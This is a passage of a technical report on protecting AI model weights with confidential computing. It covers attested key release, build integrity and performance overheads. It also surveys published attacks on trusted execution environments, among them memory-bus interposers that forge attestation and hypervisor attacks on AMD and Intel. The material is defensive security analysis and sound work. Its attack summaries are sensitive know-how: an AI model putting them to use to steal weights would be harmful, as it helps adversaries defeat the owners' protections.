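- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and exist nowhere else.
- The TEE may run only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed. This code may output the model's responses, but not the weights, the key or anything else.

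Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the condition on the key effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE. Their reading is not independent of the RAND report, because Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote that report.

A common arrangement, using H100s and the cloud provider's KMS, fails two of these conditions because its wrapping key is outside the TEE and NVIDIA does not claim to protect against physical attack. In 2024, RAND noted that GPUs lacked physical protection and asked for confidential computing only "when available". A company that uses attested key release may therefore not have reached SL4, even for this one control.

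SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. One is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training and much of their research. The other, for models in production, is a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Existing HSMs, which website certificate authorities rely on, are tamper-resistant devices that use a secret key without revealing it. RAND's version would hold the weights themselves. It could run and fine-tune the model but never output the weights, and the hardware, not just signed code, would enforce those limits.

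RAND knew of no such device in 2024, and part of its specification is unusable as written. It requires an enclosure that meets "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which has only four levels. RAND adds that the standard may not be enough and recommends seeking advice from national security agencies.

SL5 also forbids any way of recovering a lost key. This closes a route that attackers could use, but if only one enclave held the key, a single hardware failure could make the model permanently unreadable. RAND accepts this kind of risk at SL5, where it ranks secrecy well above keeping the system running.

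### Whether the approved code is safe

Approved code can still be unsafe. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* notes that "an attested application with an approved export function still has that function." The owner needs to establish that the source code is safe, that the program in the TEE was built from that source, and that nobody has tampered with the tools and libraries used to build it.

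The source is easier to audit if the program is small and rarely changes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a loader that fetches, decrypts and runs a model but contains nothing specific to that model. It should also contain no secrets, because the program is not confidential and anyone with a copy can reverse-engineer it. Reviewers look for ways that weights or keys could leak. RAND warns that the code can be dangerous even if it never copies the weights directly. For example, a function that returns a single weight can reveal the whole model if someone calls it often enough.

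Reviewers need to consider replies from outside servers as well as customers' requests. The host controls the enclave's network connection, so it can pose as one of these servers and send malformed replies that exploit a bug.

Reviewers read source code, but the TEE measures the finished program, and whoever builds the program could add something to it. A reproducible build solves this problem because the same source always produces exactly the same file. In the example, Larch could publish its program, and Brannock could build it separately and compare the measurements. Compiling the code, assembling the container and packaging it for the TEE all have to be reproducible. The build tool Bazel can do this for Google's Confidential Space. Without a reproducible build, reviewers can use tools such as BinDiff to compare the program with its source, but this takes more work and is less conclusive.

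Reproducible builds don't reveal a malicious compiler or library, because everyone who uses it gets the same malicious result and the measurements still match. Owners therefore need to minimize dependencies by starting from an empty container and adding only what the program requires. They also need to protect the build system as carefully as the weights, because an attacker who controls it can insert code that later runs where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference that showed a setup downloading its enclave-building tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with access to the network could have tampered with them.

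RAND's SL4 requires all software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for proving where and how a supplier built its software. RAND calls this "far from a guarantee", since SLSA does not cover a program's dependencies and can't detect malicious code the supplier added on purpose.

Keeping dependencies few is especially hard in AI. Serving a large model on NVIDIA GPUs generally requires NVIDIA's driver and CUDA, and often PyTorch, which add a great deal of code to an environment that is supposed to contain very little. RAND judged that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review and that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. For most deployments, these dependencies are probably the weakest part of the case that the approved code is safe.

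### Withdrawing approval and changing keys

Suppose Larch discovers a serious flaw in version 4 of its serving program and releases version 5. Version 4's measurement is still in the policy, so an intruder who controls one of Corvid's servers could start version 4, let it obtain the key, and use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. To prevent it, Larch has to remove version 4's measurement from the policy, and should do so as soon as version 5 is running. Keeping version 4 approved as a convenient fallback would leave the flaw available to attackers. The same applies to approved versions of firmware.

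Removing a measurement stops future key releases, but it doesn't take back a key that the KMS has already released, so Larch also has to shut down every running copy of version 4. If an attacker may have the data key, Larch needs to re-encrypt the weights with a new one. Changing only the wrapping key is much quicker, because the KMS wraps the same 32-byte data key again, but anyone who has that data key can still use it to decrypt the weights.

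Even full re-encryption doesn't help if the thief has already copied the old encrypted file. Someone may also steal encrypted weights today in the hope of obtaining the key or breaking the cipher years later. So encrypted weights still need access controls, though weaker ones than readable weights need.

Regular key changes limit how much a thief gains from any one key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using the same KMS key for too many copies of a model. Large models can also exceed a cipher's message size limit. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a 400 GB model needs at least six messages. Each needs a number that the owner never reuses with the same key, because reuse can reveal information about the contents and let an attacker forge messages.

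For particularly dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default. The owner connects it only when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights, so an attacker cannot send it requests the rest of the time. This suits a model that runs on a few stable machines. A large public service, where hardware fails and new servers start every day, would need its KMS online much of the time and would gain little from this approach. In either case, the KMS should log every release, and the security team can also use these logs to trigger alarms.

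### Attempts at a common format

So far, each owner has had to work out the details of key release with each cloud provider or customer. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed open standard for these arrangements. The manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the measurements and hardware evidence a system must present to receive the key. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The custodian's service must already have a record of which manifest to accept. Otherwise, an attacker could write a more permissive one, sign it with their own keys and submit it.

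The standard also covers keys already in use. A running program must renew its authorisation at set intervals, and if it fails, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. Larch could then cut off version 4 without relying on Brannock to shut it down. This still depends on the program erasing the key properly, and OPAQUE's Imran Siddique acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation article that a change of state in the Python code does not prove that the key has left memory.

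The public demonstration provides little evidence about security on real hardware. It submits one request with an approved measurement and one with a changed measurement, and the service releases a key only for the first. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that both sides run in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying suite of 91 tests also uses synthetic certificates and skips the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. Passing the suite shows that the release logic follows the specification.

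OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two commercial clouds. That is more relevant, but it is the company's own account, and a buyer would need to repeat the test on the machines they plan to use. Pogorelec also notes that nobody can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip.

TRACE, another 2026 proposal, covers attestation evidence but not the release of keys. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the research institute TII developed it and gave it to the Linux Foundation. It is meant to provide a portable record of what an AI system was running and under which conditions. A shared format could make attestation reports from different vendors easier to check, but the owner would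 still have to decide which programs to approve.

In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI recommended in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* that customers sharing a platform manage their own keys, and that the platform be able to restrict decryption to designated accelerators. Because these are recommendations and not requirements, a platform can conform to the standard without offering either feature, so a customer who needs them has to ask for them.

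### Common mistakes and how to find them

Many of the mistakes below come from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks. An owner can check for them before deployment, using a dummy key and dummy weights for any test that tries to obtain a key.

| Mistake | How it would show |
|---|---|
| The KMS policy allows some requests without attestation | A test request from an ordinary machine gets the key |
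| The KMS accepts enclaves in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect them | A test enclave in debug mode gets the key |
| The KMS does not check that a report is fresh | The same report works twice |
| The policy ignores the GPU or the program's arguments | The key still arrives after a tester changes either one |
| Too many people can edit the policy | The KMS permissions include people who have no clearance to access the weights |
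| An old version is still approved | The policy contains a measurement that matches no program in current use |
| The program doesn't match the audited source | An independent build produces a different measurement |
| The enclave can reach services it doesn't need | Its network rules list services that the current version never contacts |
| A readable copy of the weights remains outside the TEE | A search of training and backup storage finds it |

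## What confidential computing costs, and whether training can use it

Confidential mode barely slows an accelerator's arithmetic. In *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a B300 in this mode multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from moving data and commands into and out of the GPU, so it depends on how often a program does this and how much it moves. The same hardware can lose 1% of its output with one setup and 39% with another.

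### Where the time goes

Yin and Wang found that encrypting data and passing it through the bounce buffer cut the transfer rate to a B300 from 55 GB to 11 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on a B200 and found that only one CPU core was encrypting data for each GPU. Extra threads didn't help. Yin and Wang reached 34 GB per second by running several processes, each with its own secure channels, but opening and closing eight sets of channels took about nine seconds.

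Confidential mode also prevents programs from copying data while they do other work. A serving program normally prepares the next step while it copies finished tokens back to the CPU. In confidential mode, the program can't continue until the copy finishes, so the GPU sits idle. In Asad and Grunseid's test of a small model, Qwen3-8B, with 64 simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced GPU utilization from 74% to 57% and output by 39%.

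Sending commands to the GPU adds a separate delay. The CPU controls the GPU by launching small programs called kernels, and each launch goes through an encrypted channel. On a single B200, a launch took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing, compared with 3.45 without it. Asad and Grunseid tested a model with 9 billion weights on vLLM, a widely used serving program, which made about 185 launches for every step of text generation. The extra 12 microseconds per launch lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds.

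Operators can avoid most of this delay with CUDA graphs, which record a sequence of kernels so that the CPU can launch them together. In a synthetic test, a step with separate launches took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode as in ordinary mode. With the whole step in one graph, it took 4% longer.

GPUs that share a model must also encrypt the NVLink traffic between them. On four B200s, encryption reduced bandwidth by 11% to 18% and nearly quadrupled the delay for a small message, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Many models rely on all-reduce, an operation in which the GPUs add up their partial results and share the total. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for all-reduce, but their figures show a drop from 185 to 156 GB per second, which is 16%.

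The fixed delays matter less for large models and large batches (groups of requests processed together). Confidential mode adds the same 12 microseconds to each launch however long the kernel runs, so the delay is a smaller share of the total time when each kernel has more work to do. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama model with 8 billion weights on an H200. Confidential mode increased the time between tokens by 74% with one request at a time, but by 35% with 64 requests at a time.

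Link encryption causes more slowdown as batches grow, because bigger batches send more data between GPUs. When Asad and Grunseid ran a large model on eight GPUs, they measured no performance loss with up to eight simultaneous requests and about 5% with 64 or more.

### Measurements of model serving

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark is the most detailed for Blackwell. They compared confidential and ordinary mode on one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX, using the same GPUs and disks for both. For older hardware, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares TEEs on CPUs and GPUs.

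| Source | Hardware | Model and software | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights, tuned | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | The same | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, untuned | 34% to 39% |
| Yin and Wang | 1 B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion weights, untuned | 13% to 28% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama2, 7 billion weights | 4% to 8% |
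| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 Intel server CPU | Llama2, 7 billion weights | Under 10% |
| NVIDIA (the vendor) | B300 system | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights, tuned | 1% to 7.5% |

The MiniMax results are for 32 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a reply of 2,048. Asad and Grunseid repeated these tests five times in each mode. Most of their other results come from single runs, which are noisy. Two single runs of this workload on eight GPUs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%. The loss was larger with shorter replies (14% at 256 tokens) because the GPUs exchange far more data while processing the prompt than while producing each new token.

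The low figures depend on software patches that most serving programs did not yet include by default. The most important one moves the blocking copy to a separate thread so that the rest of the program can continue. Asad and Grunseid say the patches reduce the performance loss on a single GPU from over 30% to under 1%, but their main comparison also switches from a model with 8 billion weights to one with 72 billion, which would lose less performance even without the patches. The time per token on a single GPU is better evidence. The copying patch cut it from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matches ordinary mode.

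Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, recovered much of the lost speed by turning off a vLLM feature that tries to overlap copying with computation. This raised output in confidential mode from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining slowdown from confidential mode at about 1%, because ordinary mode with the same feature off produced 4,153. But an operator in ordinary mode would leave the feature on and get 4,522, so the practical slowdown is 9%.

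A busy server also loses more performance than a quiet one. When Yin and Wang limited how fast requests arrived, the loss was only 1.1% because the GPU had spare capacity. Tests run below full load may therefore understate the loss at full load.

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. Only two of the 14 throughput results in its table reach that level, so 95% or 96% would be a safer expectation for a similar setup.

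CPUs can protect small models without a confidential GPU, and Chrapek and colleagues found cases where this was cheaper than using an H100. CPUs work less well for large models. Spreading a model over two processors raised the performance loss to between 12% and 24%, partly because the link between them also encrypts its traffic. Llama2 with 70 billion weights needed two processors and was slower than the researchers' target of 200 milliseconds per word, which is roughly human reading speed.

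### Training on one server

During training, accelerators typically work on different examples and then combine their gradients before the next step. They exchange far more data than when serving a model, so encryption between them matters more.

An early estimate of the overhead was discouraging. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a common training method in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model. NVIDIA had not yet released drivers for this kind of training in confidential mode, so the researchers wrote their own encryption code and ran it on the GPUs.

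In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes pieces of its gradients to the next. With *n* GPUs and *k* all-reduces per training step, each GPU performs 4 × *k* × (*n* − 1) encryption or decryption operations. GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, needed 142 all-reduces per step, so each of four GPUs performed 1,704 operations. Its training steps took 41.6 times as long as without encryption, and the average across six models was 8.7 times as long. Lee and colleagues then combined the gradients into fewer, larger messages, which reduced GPT-2-XL's step time to about three times normal.

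These results are now mostly of historical interest because Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic in hardware, while Lee and colleagues' code competed with training for the GPU's computing power. GPT-2-XL was also an extreme case, because each GPU processed only one example per step and so had little computation to do between exchanges. The researchers checked their code against a real H100 in confidential mode and came within 16%, but they used a single GPU, so they could not check the overhead of encryption between GPUs.

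Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a much smaller slowdown on eight B200 GPUs. Training steps for a model with 41 billion weights went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13% longer. Steps took 11% longer for a model with about 43 billion weights that uses only some of them for each token. They attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

The overhead rose to 24% when they trained the first model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so they recommend 16-bit training. However, 8-bit training is meant to save time, and here it was slower than 16-bit training even in ordinary mode, so a better-tuned setup might give a different result.

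A developer can therefore already train or fine-tune a model confidentially on one eight-GPU server, if they can accept training that takes 10% to 13% longer.

### What large-scale pre-training still lacks

Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data, can take thousands of accelerators in many servers. The main obstacle to doing this with confidential computing is traffic between servers, which none of these measurements covers. Asad and Grunseid found in 2026 that confidential mode still blocked GPUDirect RDMA, the direct path between GPU memory and the network card, so data had to pass through the slow bounce buffers at both ends.

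Suppose many servers each train a copy of the 41-billion-weight model. At two bytes each, the gradients take up 82 GB, or about 10 GB per GPU. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends nearly twice that amount, which takes about two seconds at 10 GB per second. By this rough estimate, sending gradients would add another 13% to a 15.8-second step. Ordinary clusters hide much of this time by computing while they send, but that is harder when data copies block the program.

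A cluster with thousands of accelerators also needs many separate TEEs. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* requires an operator to assign all the GPUs on a server to one confidential virtual machine. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with eight per server, would need 1,250 of these virtual machines. Each would have to verify the others before sharing gradients with them, and whenever a server failed, its replacement would have to do the same.

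The connections inside a server aren't fully verifiable either. Yin and Wang found that a B300 user could attest the GPUs, but not the host software that sets up the switches between them or the routes it programs. The user still has to trust the operator for both.

Vera Rubin could make the problem smaller. If each rack of 72 GPUs works as one protected domain, as NVIDIA describes, 10,000 accelerators would need 139 domains instead of 1,250. Tech Edition reports NVIDIA's claim that its networking platform can encrypt traffic at up to 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second, about ten times the bounce-buffer rate. But that speed doesn't help much unless confidential GPUs can send data directly to the network. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to allow this once both the GPU and the network card support it. There appear to be no public measurements of training on Rubin in confidential mode.

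There is no public evidence yet that confidential pre-training works on thousands of accelerators. A developer would have to protect most of a run that large by other means, such as the isolated network that RAND expects at SL5. The developer could still use confidential computing for smaller training jobs and for serving the finished model.

### The bill for a large cluster

Suppose a company serves a model on 10,000 accelerators and confidential mode reduces their output by 5%, to that of 9,500. To restore the original output, the company needs 10,000 ÷ 0.95, or about 10,526 accelerators. The increase is 526 rather than 500 because the new accelerators are slower too. They would need 66 eight-GPU servers.

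The company would need 309 more accelerators at a 3% loss and about 6,400 more at a 39% loss. If training steps took 13% longer, it would need at least 1,300 more for training. The number could be higher because adding accelerators also adds traffic between them.

Confidential computing also makes debugging harder. In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) warns that its tools for profiling GPU programs don't work in full confidential mode and that its usual timing function gives inaccurate results. Software that uses this function to choose the fastest kernel may therefore choose a slow one. Developer mode allows profiling but fails attestation, so a properly configured key service won't release the real weights. Engineers can use dummy weights instead, though the profiling itself slows the system. Even simple measurements can be wrong. An early test by Asad and Grunseid showed a 16% performance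 loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because earlier jobs had left the GPU in an abnormal state. They had to reboot between runs to get reliable results.

Recovering from a crash takes longer with confidential computing. If the GPU's driver shuts down, the session keys are lost, and the GPU has to reset and erase its memory before it can start a new session. NVIDIA recommends a setting that keeps the driver running between jobs. In the eight-GPU mode for Hopper, a long job can also crash when the counter used for encryption runs out. The only way NVIDIA offers to change the keys in that mode is to restart the virtual machine, so operators need to schedule restarts.

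After a restart, the weights have to cross the slow link to the GPU again. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with the default software, 57 seconds with eight threads, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they designed for confidential mode. They tested the loaders only in confidential mode, so it's unclear how much of the 287 seconds was due to encryption. If a cluster had a hardware failure every hour and each one stopped all work for 287 seconds, it would lose 8% of its time, more than the 5% slowdown in the example. With the faster loader, it would lose about 0.2%.

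None of these studies measured staff time, but Yin and Wang tried five patches that recovered little before they found the vLLM setting that helped. A team that depends on patches has to maintain them through each software update and approve the new measurements in its key policy. This work takes roughly the same effort for eight accelerators as for 10,000. A company with 10,000 accelerators that cuts its loss from 39% to 3% avoids buying about 6,000 more, which easily justifies a team of engineers. A group with one server may do better to accept a slower system or rent one that a provider has already tuned.

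## Where confidential computing fails

In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke the protections of Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines, sometimes with cheap hardware and sometimes with software alone. Most of these attacks target the CPU, but they also threaten model weights on a GPU because NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the confidential virtual machine.

### Cheap devices on the memory bus

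An attacker with physical access to a server can install an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, so the interposer captures only ciphertext. However, the memory encryption in server TEEs is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. This lets an observer recognise values that recur. The encryption also lacks freshness, so the processor can't detect whether it is reading the latest data or an old copy.

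*TEE.fail* traces the deterministic encryption to a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Intel's earlier SGX enclaves for PCs had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory. The server version uses weaker encryption so that it can protect up to 1 TB.

Their attack, disclosed in October 2025, exploits this. An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for observing a server's memory traffic at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. On a fully updated Intel server, the researchers extracted the key behind the machine's attestation reports, which let them sign reports for programs running outside any TEE. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A GPU workload therefore passed both the CPU and GPU checks while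 running unprotected.

Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest servers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists AMD attestation keys among the attack's results, but Chuang and colleagues describe only the program's own keys. The attack is still serious because a program that handles model weights also handles keys.

Two other interposers from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, work on DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, WireTap produces fake SGX attestations. Servers for recent GPUs mostly use DDR5, so TEE.fail and the newer DDRop matter more for AI.

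| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Reads and changes SGX memory, fakes SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Fakes SGX attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Fakes SGX and TDX attestation, steals keys from SEV-SNP machines |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Reads TDX memory, fakes TDX attestation, interferes with SEV-SNP memory |

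*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits the lack of freshness. Its device drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and slowed the memory down, which an operator might notice. The DDRop device is small and runs at full speed. The attacker needs one brief visit to install it and then works entirely through software.

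On Intel TDX, the attacker can switch a customer's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory and restore it, leaving its attestation unchanged. They can also start their own malicious virtual machine and give it the measurement of an approved one. TDX's stronger setting, cryptographic integrity, blocks the first attack but not the second. These results contradict Asad and Grunseid's claim that TDX hardware detects the replay of old memory.

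The equipment for all four attacks fits the $1,000 to $10,000 budgets in the bottom two rows of RAND's scale. The attacker also needs skill, control of the host's software and access to the machine, so the equipment's price alone understates the difficulty. DDRop's $159 covers parts but not research or assembly. However, its designers have published the full plans, so the next attacker needs less skill than they did.

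De Meulemeester and colleagues mention that attackers could gain access as technicians or contractors, by tampering with hardware in transit, or through governments that compel an operator to cooperate. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind the Battering RAM attack, said maintenance staff could carry it out without leaving a trace.

### Whether "out of scope" is an acceptable answer

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a response to TEE.fail, states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SC Media reports that Intel doesn't plan one either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption through an update, so processors already in use will stay vulnerable. NVIDIA also treats physical attacks as out of scope. The vendors' position matches their documentation,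 which assumes that the data centre's operator guards the machines, so whether it is acceptable depends on who that operator is.

The exclusion matters even to a developer that guards the racks in its own data centre, because TEE.fail doesn't require access to that developer's servers. If the developer's key management service (KMS) accepts any genuine Intel machine, an attacker could buy an Intel server, extract its attestation key in private, and use a forged report to get the key to the weights from the KMS. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a connection to the KMS.

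The best remedy is for the KMS to accept only specific processors that the owner knows are in a guarded building. Chuang and colleagues call this CPU whitelisting. The list should also include GPUs, because the researchers passed off another computer's GPU as their own. Hardware in a large data centre fails every day, so the list needs frequent updates, and each update needs the same approvals as any other change to the KMS policy.

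With such a list in place, the attacker has to reach one of the listed machines. To make that difficult, the *SL5 Standard* by Thiergart and colleagues calls for entrances that admit one person at a time, a rule that nobody enters sensitive areas alone, and shielded racks that block radio emissions. The draft still leaves open how much shielding the racks need. It also recommends inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays. These inspections could reveal an interposer planted during shipping.

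A developer that rents servers is in a weaker position. Many renters want confidential computing because they don't trust the cloud operator, but since vendors exclude physical attacks, renters still have to trust that operator's guards, technicians and suppliers. The TEE still helps against other customers, remote hackers and administrators who never touch the hardware. Some services now offer evidence that a processor is in a particular secure data centre. This rules out a server on the attacker's own premises, but not a dishonest technician in the verified building, and the renter has to trust whoever provides the evidence.

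The exclusion causes the most trouble when a customer runs the model on its own premises. If Brannock, the hospital group from the earlier example, had bought its servers instead of renting them, it would have unlimited time alone with machines that Larch had approved. A $159 device costs little compared with training a large model, so Larch shouldn't rely on current TEEs to protect its most valuable weights from such a customer. Larch would need hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys, or it could keep those weights in its own data centre and let Brannock send requests over the network.

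Knowing which machine is at the other end of a connection also matters for attacks that need no physical access. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Sardar's team found that an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the client verifies a legitimate one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects products including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The protocol verifies the software but not the server's location, so an owner who uses attested TLS to deliver keys also needs to verify the identity of the machine that will receive them.

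### Attacks through the host's software

Some attacks need only control of the hypervisor, which a cloud operator has by design and an intruder may gain. Researchers published at least three such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026.

*StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes how a malicious host can run its own code inside a confidential virtual machine. From outside the virtual machine, the host changes a value that the processor uses to keep track of a program's position and data. According to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, the flaw affects five generations of AMD's Zen processors.

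The attack in *Mior* (2026) interferes with the connections inside the processor while it starts up. As a result, the processor never properly sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns which part of memory, yet its start-up checks still pass. The host can then read or change protected memory and forge attestation reports.

*SKYFALL* is a side-channel attack, meaning that it recovers secrets from traces a computation leaves behind, in this case data in a small, fast memory inside the CPU. The table gives the requirements for all three attacks. Its AMD release dates for Mior and Skyfall are from The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

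| Attack | What the attacker must control | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, on a machine where two programs share a processor core | Turn off core sharing (simultaneous multithreading) |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS, the firmware that starts the server | AMD firmware from August 2026, with platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | AMD microcode from August 2026, with platform firmware planned for November |

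Unlike the weaknesses in memory encryption, these flaws can be fixed without a new processor. However, AMD sends platform firmware to server makers, who have to build updates from it for their own machines, and the operator then has to install them. A renter can't install the updates but can refuse to send keys to a machine that doesn't have them. AMD ties its attestation signing keys to firmware versions, so an outdated machine should not be able to pass as a current one. Owners should therefore raise the minimum version in their KMS policy as soon as enough of their machines have the update.

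Switching to Intel wouldn't remove the risk. Unmitigated Risk's timeline lists two 2024 attacks on TDX, TDXdown and Heckler. It also lists HyperTheft, which extracted model weights that same year by observing changes in encrypted memory. HyperTheft is especially relevant here because most demonstrations steal keys or passwords instead. AMD's newest processors hide ciphertext from the hypervisor to prevent attacks of this kind, but TEE.fail showed that an interposer can still observe it.

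There is less evidence about attacks on the GPU itself. One concern is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses parts of memory so often that nearby bits flip. The main danger to a model is tampering, since a flipped bit can corrupt a weight. NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting memory as the defence, but *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) reports that an attack called GPUThor casts doubt on this advice for workstation GPUs. The attack may not work on data centre GPUs such as the H100 and B200, which use a different type of memory, but it shows that error correction alone doesn't guarantee safety.

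A workload may also leak information to others on the same server. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a timing channel between GPUs that share a host's memory. Timing usually reveals patterns of activity, which is far less information than a full set of weights. Yin and Wang note that an operator can divide a B300 server among several customers, in groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs, while the switches stay shared. An owner of valuable weights can avoid sharing the server by renting all eight GPUs.

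An attacker may not need the hypervisor if the approved program has a bug that a request to the model can exploit. A mistake in the KMS policy can have the same result, as can an old program version that the owner forgot to remove from the policy. The remedy is to keep the program small and continuously look for flaws in it.

### What a working TEE still allows

A TEE can work as designed and still let approved code leak the weights. For example, if a serving program saves its memory to an outside disk whenever it crashes, the TEE will let it write out the weights too. Reviewers have to find such functions before they approve the program.

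Reviewing each operation separately may not be enough. GPU programs consist of many small kernels, and Thiergart and colleagues warn of "composition attacks", in which someone combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. One kernel might copy a block of memory, another might change its format, and a third might send results to the host. All three are normal parts of running a model, but an attacker who can choose their order and inputs could use them to send the model's weights out of the GPU.

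According to the SL5 draft, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. The draft identifies two other gaps in NVIDIA's Blackwell. Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification both depend on a TEE on the CPU, and its threat model excludes physical attacks. The dependence on the CPU makes composition attacks more plausible, because an attacker who compromises the confidential virtual machine can then send commands to the GPU.

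SL5 would instead make the accelerator an independent security domain. The chip would have its own key storage and run only signed code. It would receive weights as ciphertext, decrypt them internally, and block the host from accessing its memory even if an attacker fully controlled the host. Every link between accelerators would be encrypted, and tamper protection would cover every part of the chip that holds unencrypted data, including the compute cores.

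The draft names two promising remedies for composition attacks. The first is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require an owner to trust the CPU. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. A developer can't add this design to existing GPUs and would have to persuade a chip maker to build it. Thiergart and colleagues say that such features take years to develop and that customers have to get involved while the vendor is still designing the chip.

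The second remedy is to combine many small operations into larger "fused" kernels and verify that the kernels can't leak weights, alone or in combination. A developer can do this without a chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software more complex. The approach seems best suited to serving a finished model, which repeats the same operations. Researchers constantly need new operations when they train models or study their internals, and the draft lists as an open question whether either remedy is feasible for such work.

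A TEE does not protect the weights from people who are entitled to use them. A researcher with permission to examine a model's weights needs software that reveals at least some of them. To limit the risk from these people, the SL5 draft relies on vetting and shared control. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels and calls for verified interviews for the top two. Two people must approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is sufficient against the most capable states and says companies may need government help. It also leaves open whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in places such as California and Illinois, where privacy laws restrict monitoring.

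### Protecting weights inside the accelerator

The interposers described above don't work on a GPU's high-bandwidth memory, because it isn't on a removable module. But the weights are probably stored there in plaintext, so an attacker who managed to probe inside the package might read them. Probing inside the package is much harder than adding a board to a memory slot.

*CloakLM*, by Jain and colleagues, is a way to make stolen model weights less useful. Software such as PyTorch normally stores weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Someone with a raw copy of the memory can use these patterns to find where each layer begins and reconstruct the model. CloakLM shuffles the layers and the pieces within them, then scatters the data across physical memory. The serving program can still run the model normally because it has a map of where the pieces are, which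 a thief who copies only the scattered data would lack.

Jain and colleagues report that CloakLM strongly resists this kind of reconstruction while running at close to normal speed. It needs no new hardware, so a developer can use it now. Its stated goal is "cost imposition, not secrecy", and the values remain readable. CloakLM offers no protection if the attacker can read the map or controls the operating system, hypervisor or firmware. It is therefore best used in addition to confidential mode, which is meant to keep a hostile hypervisor out.

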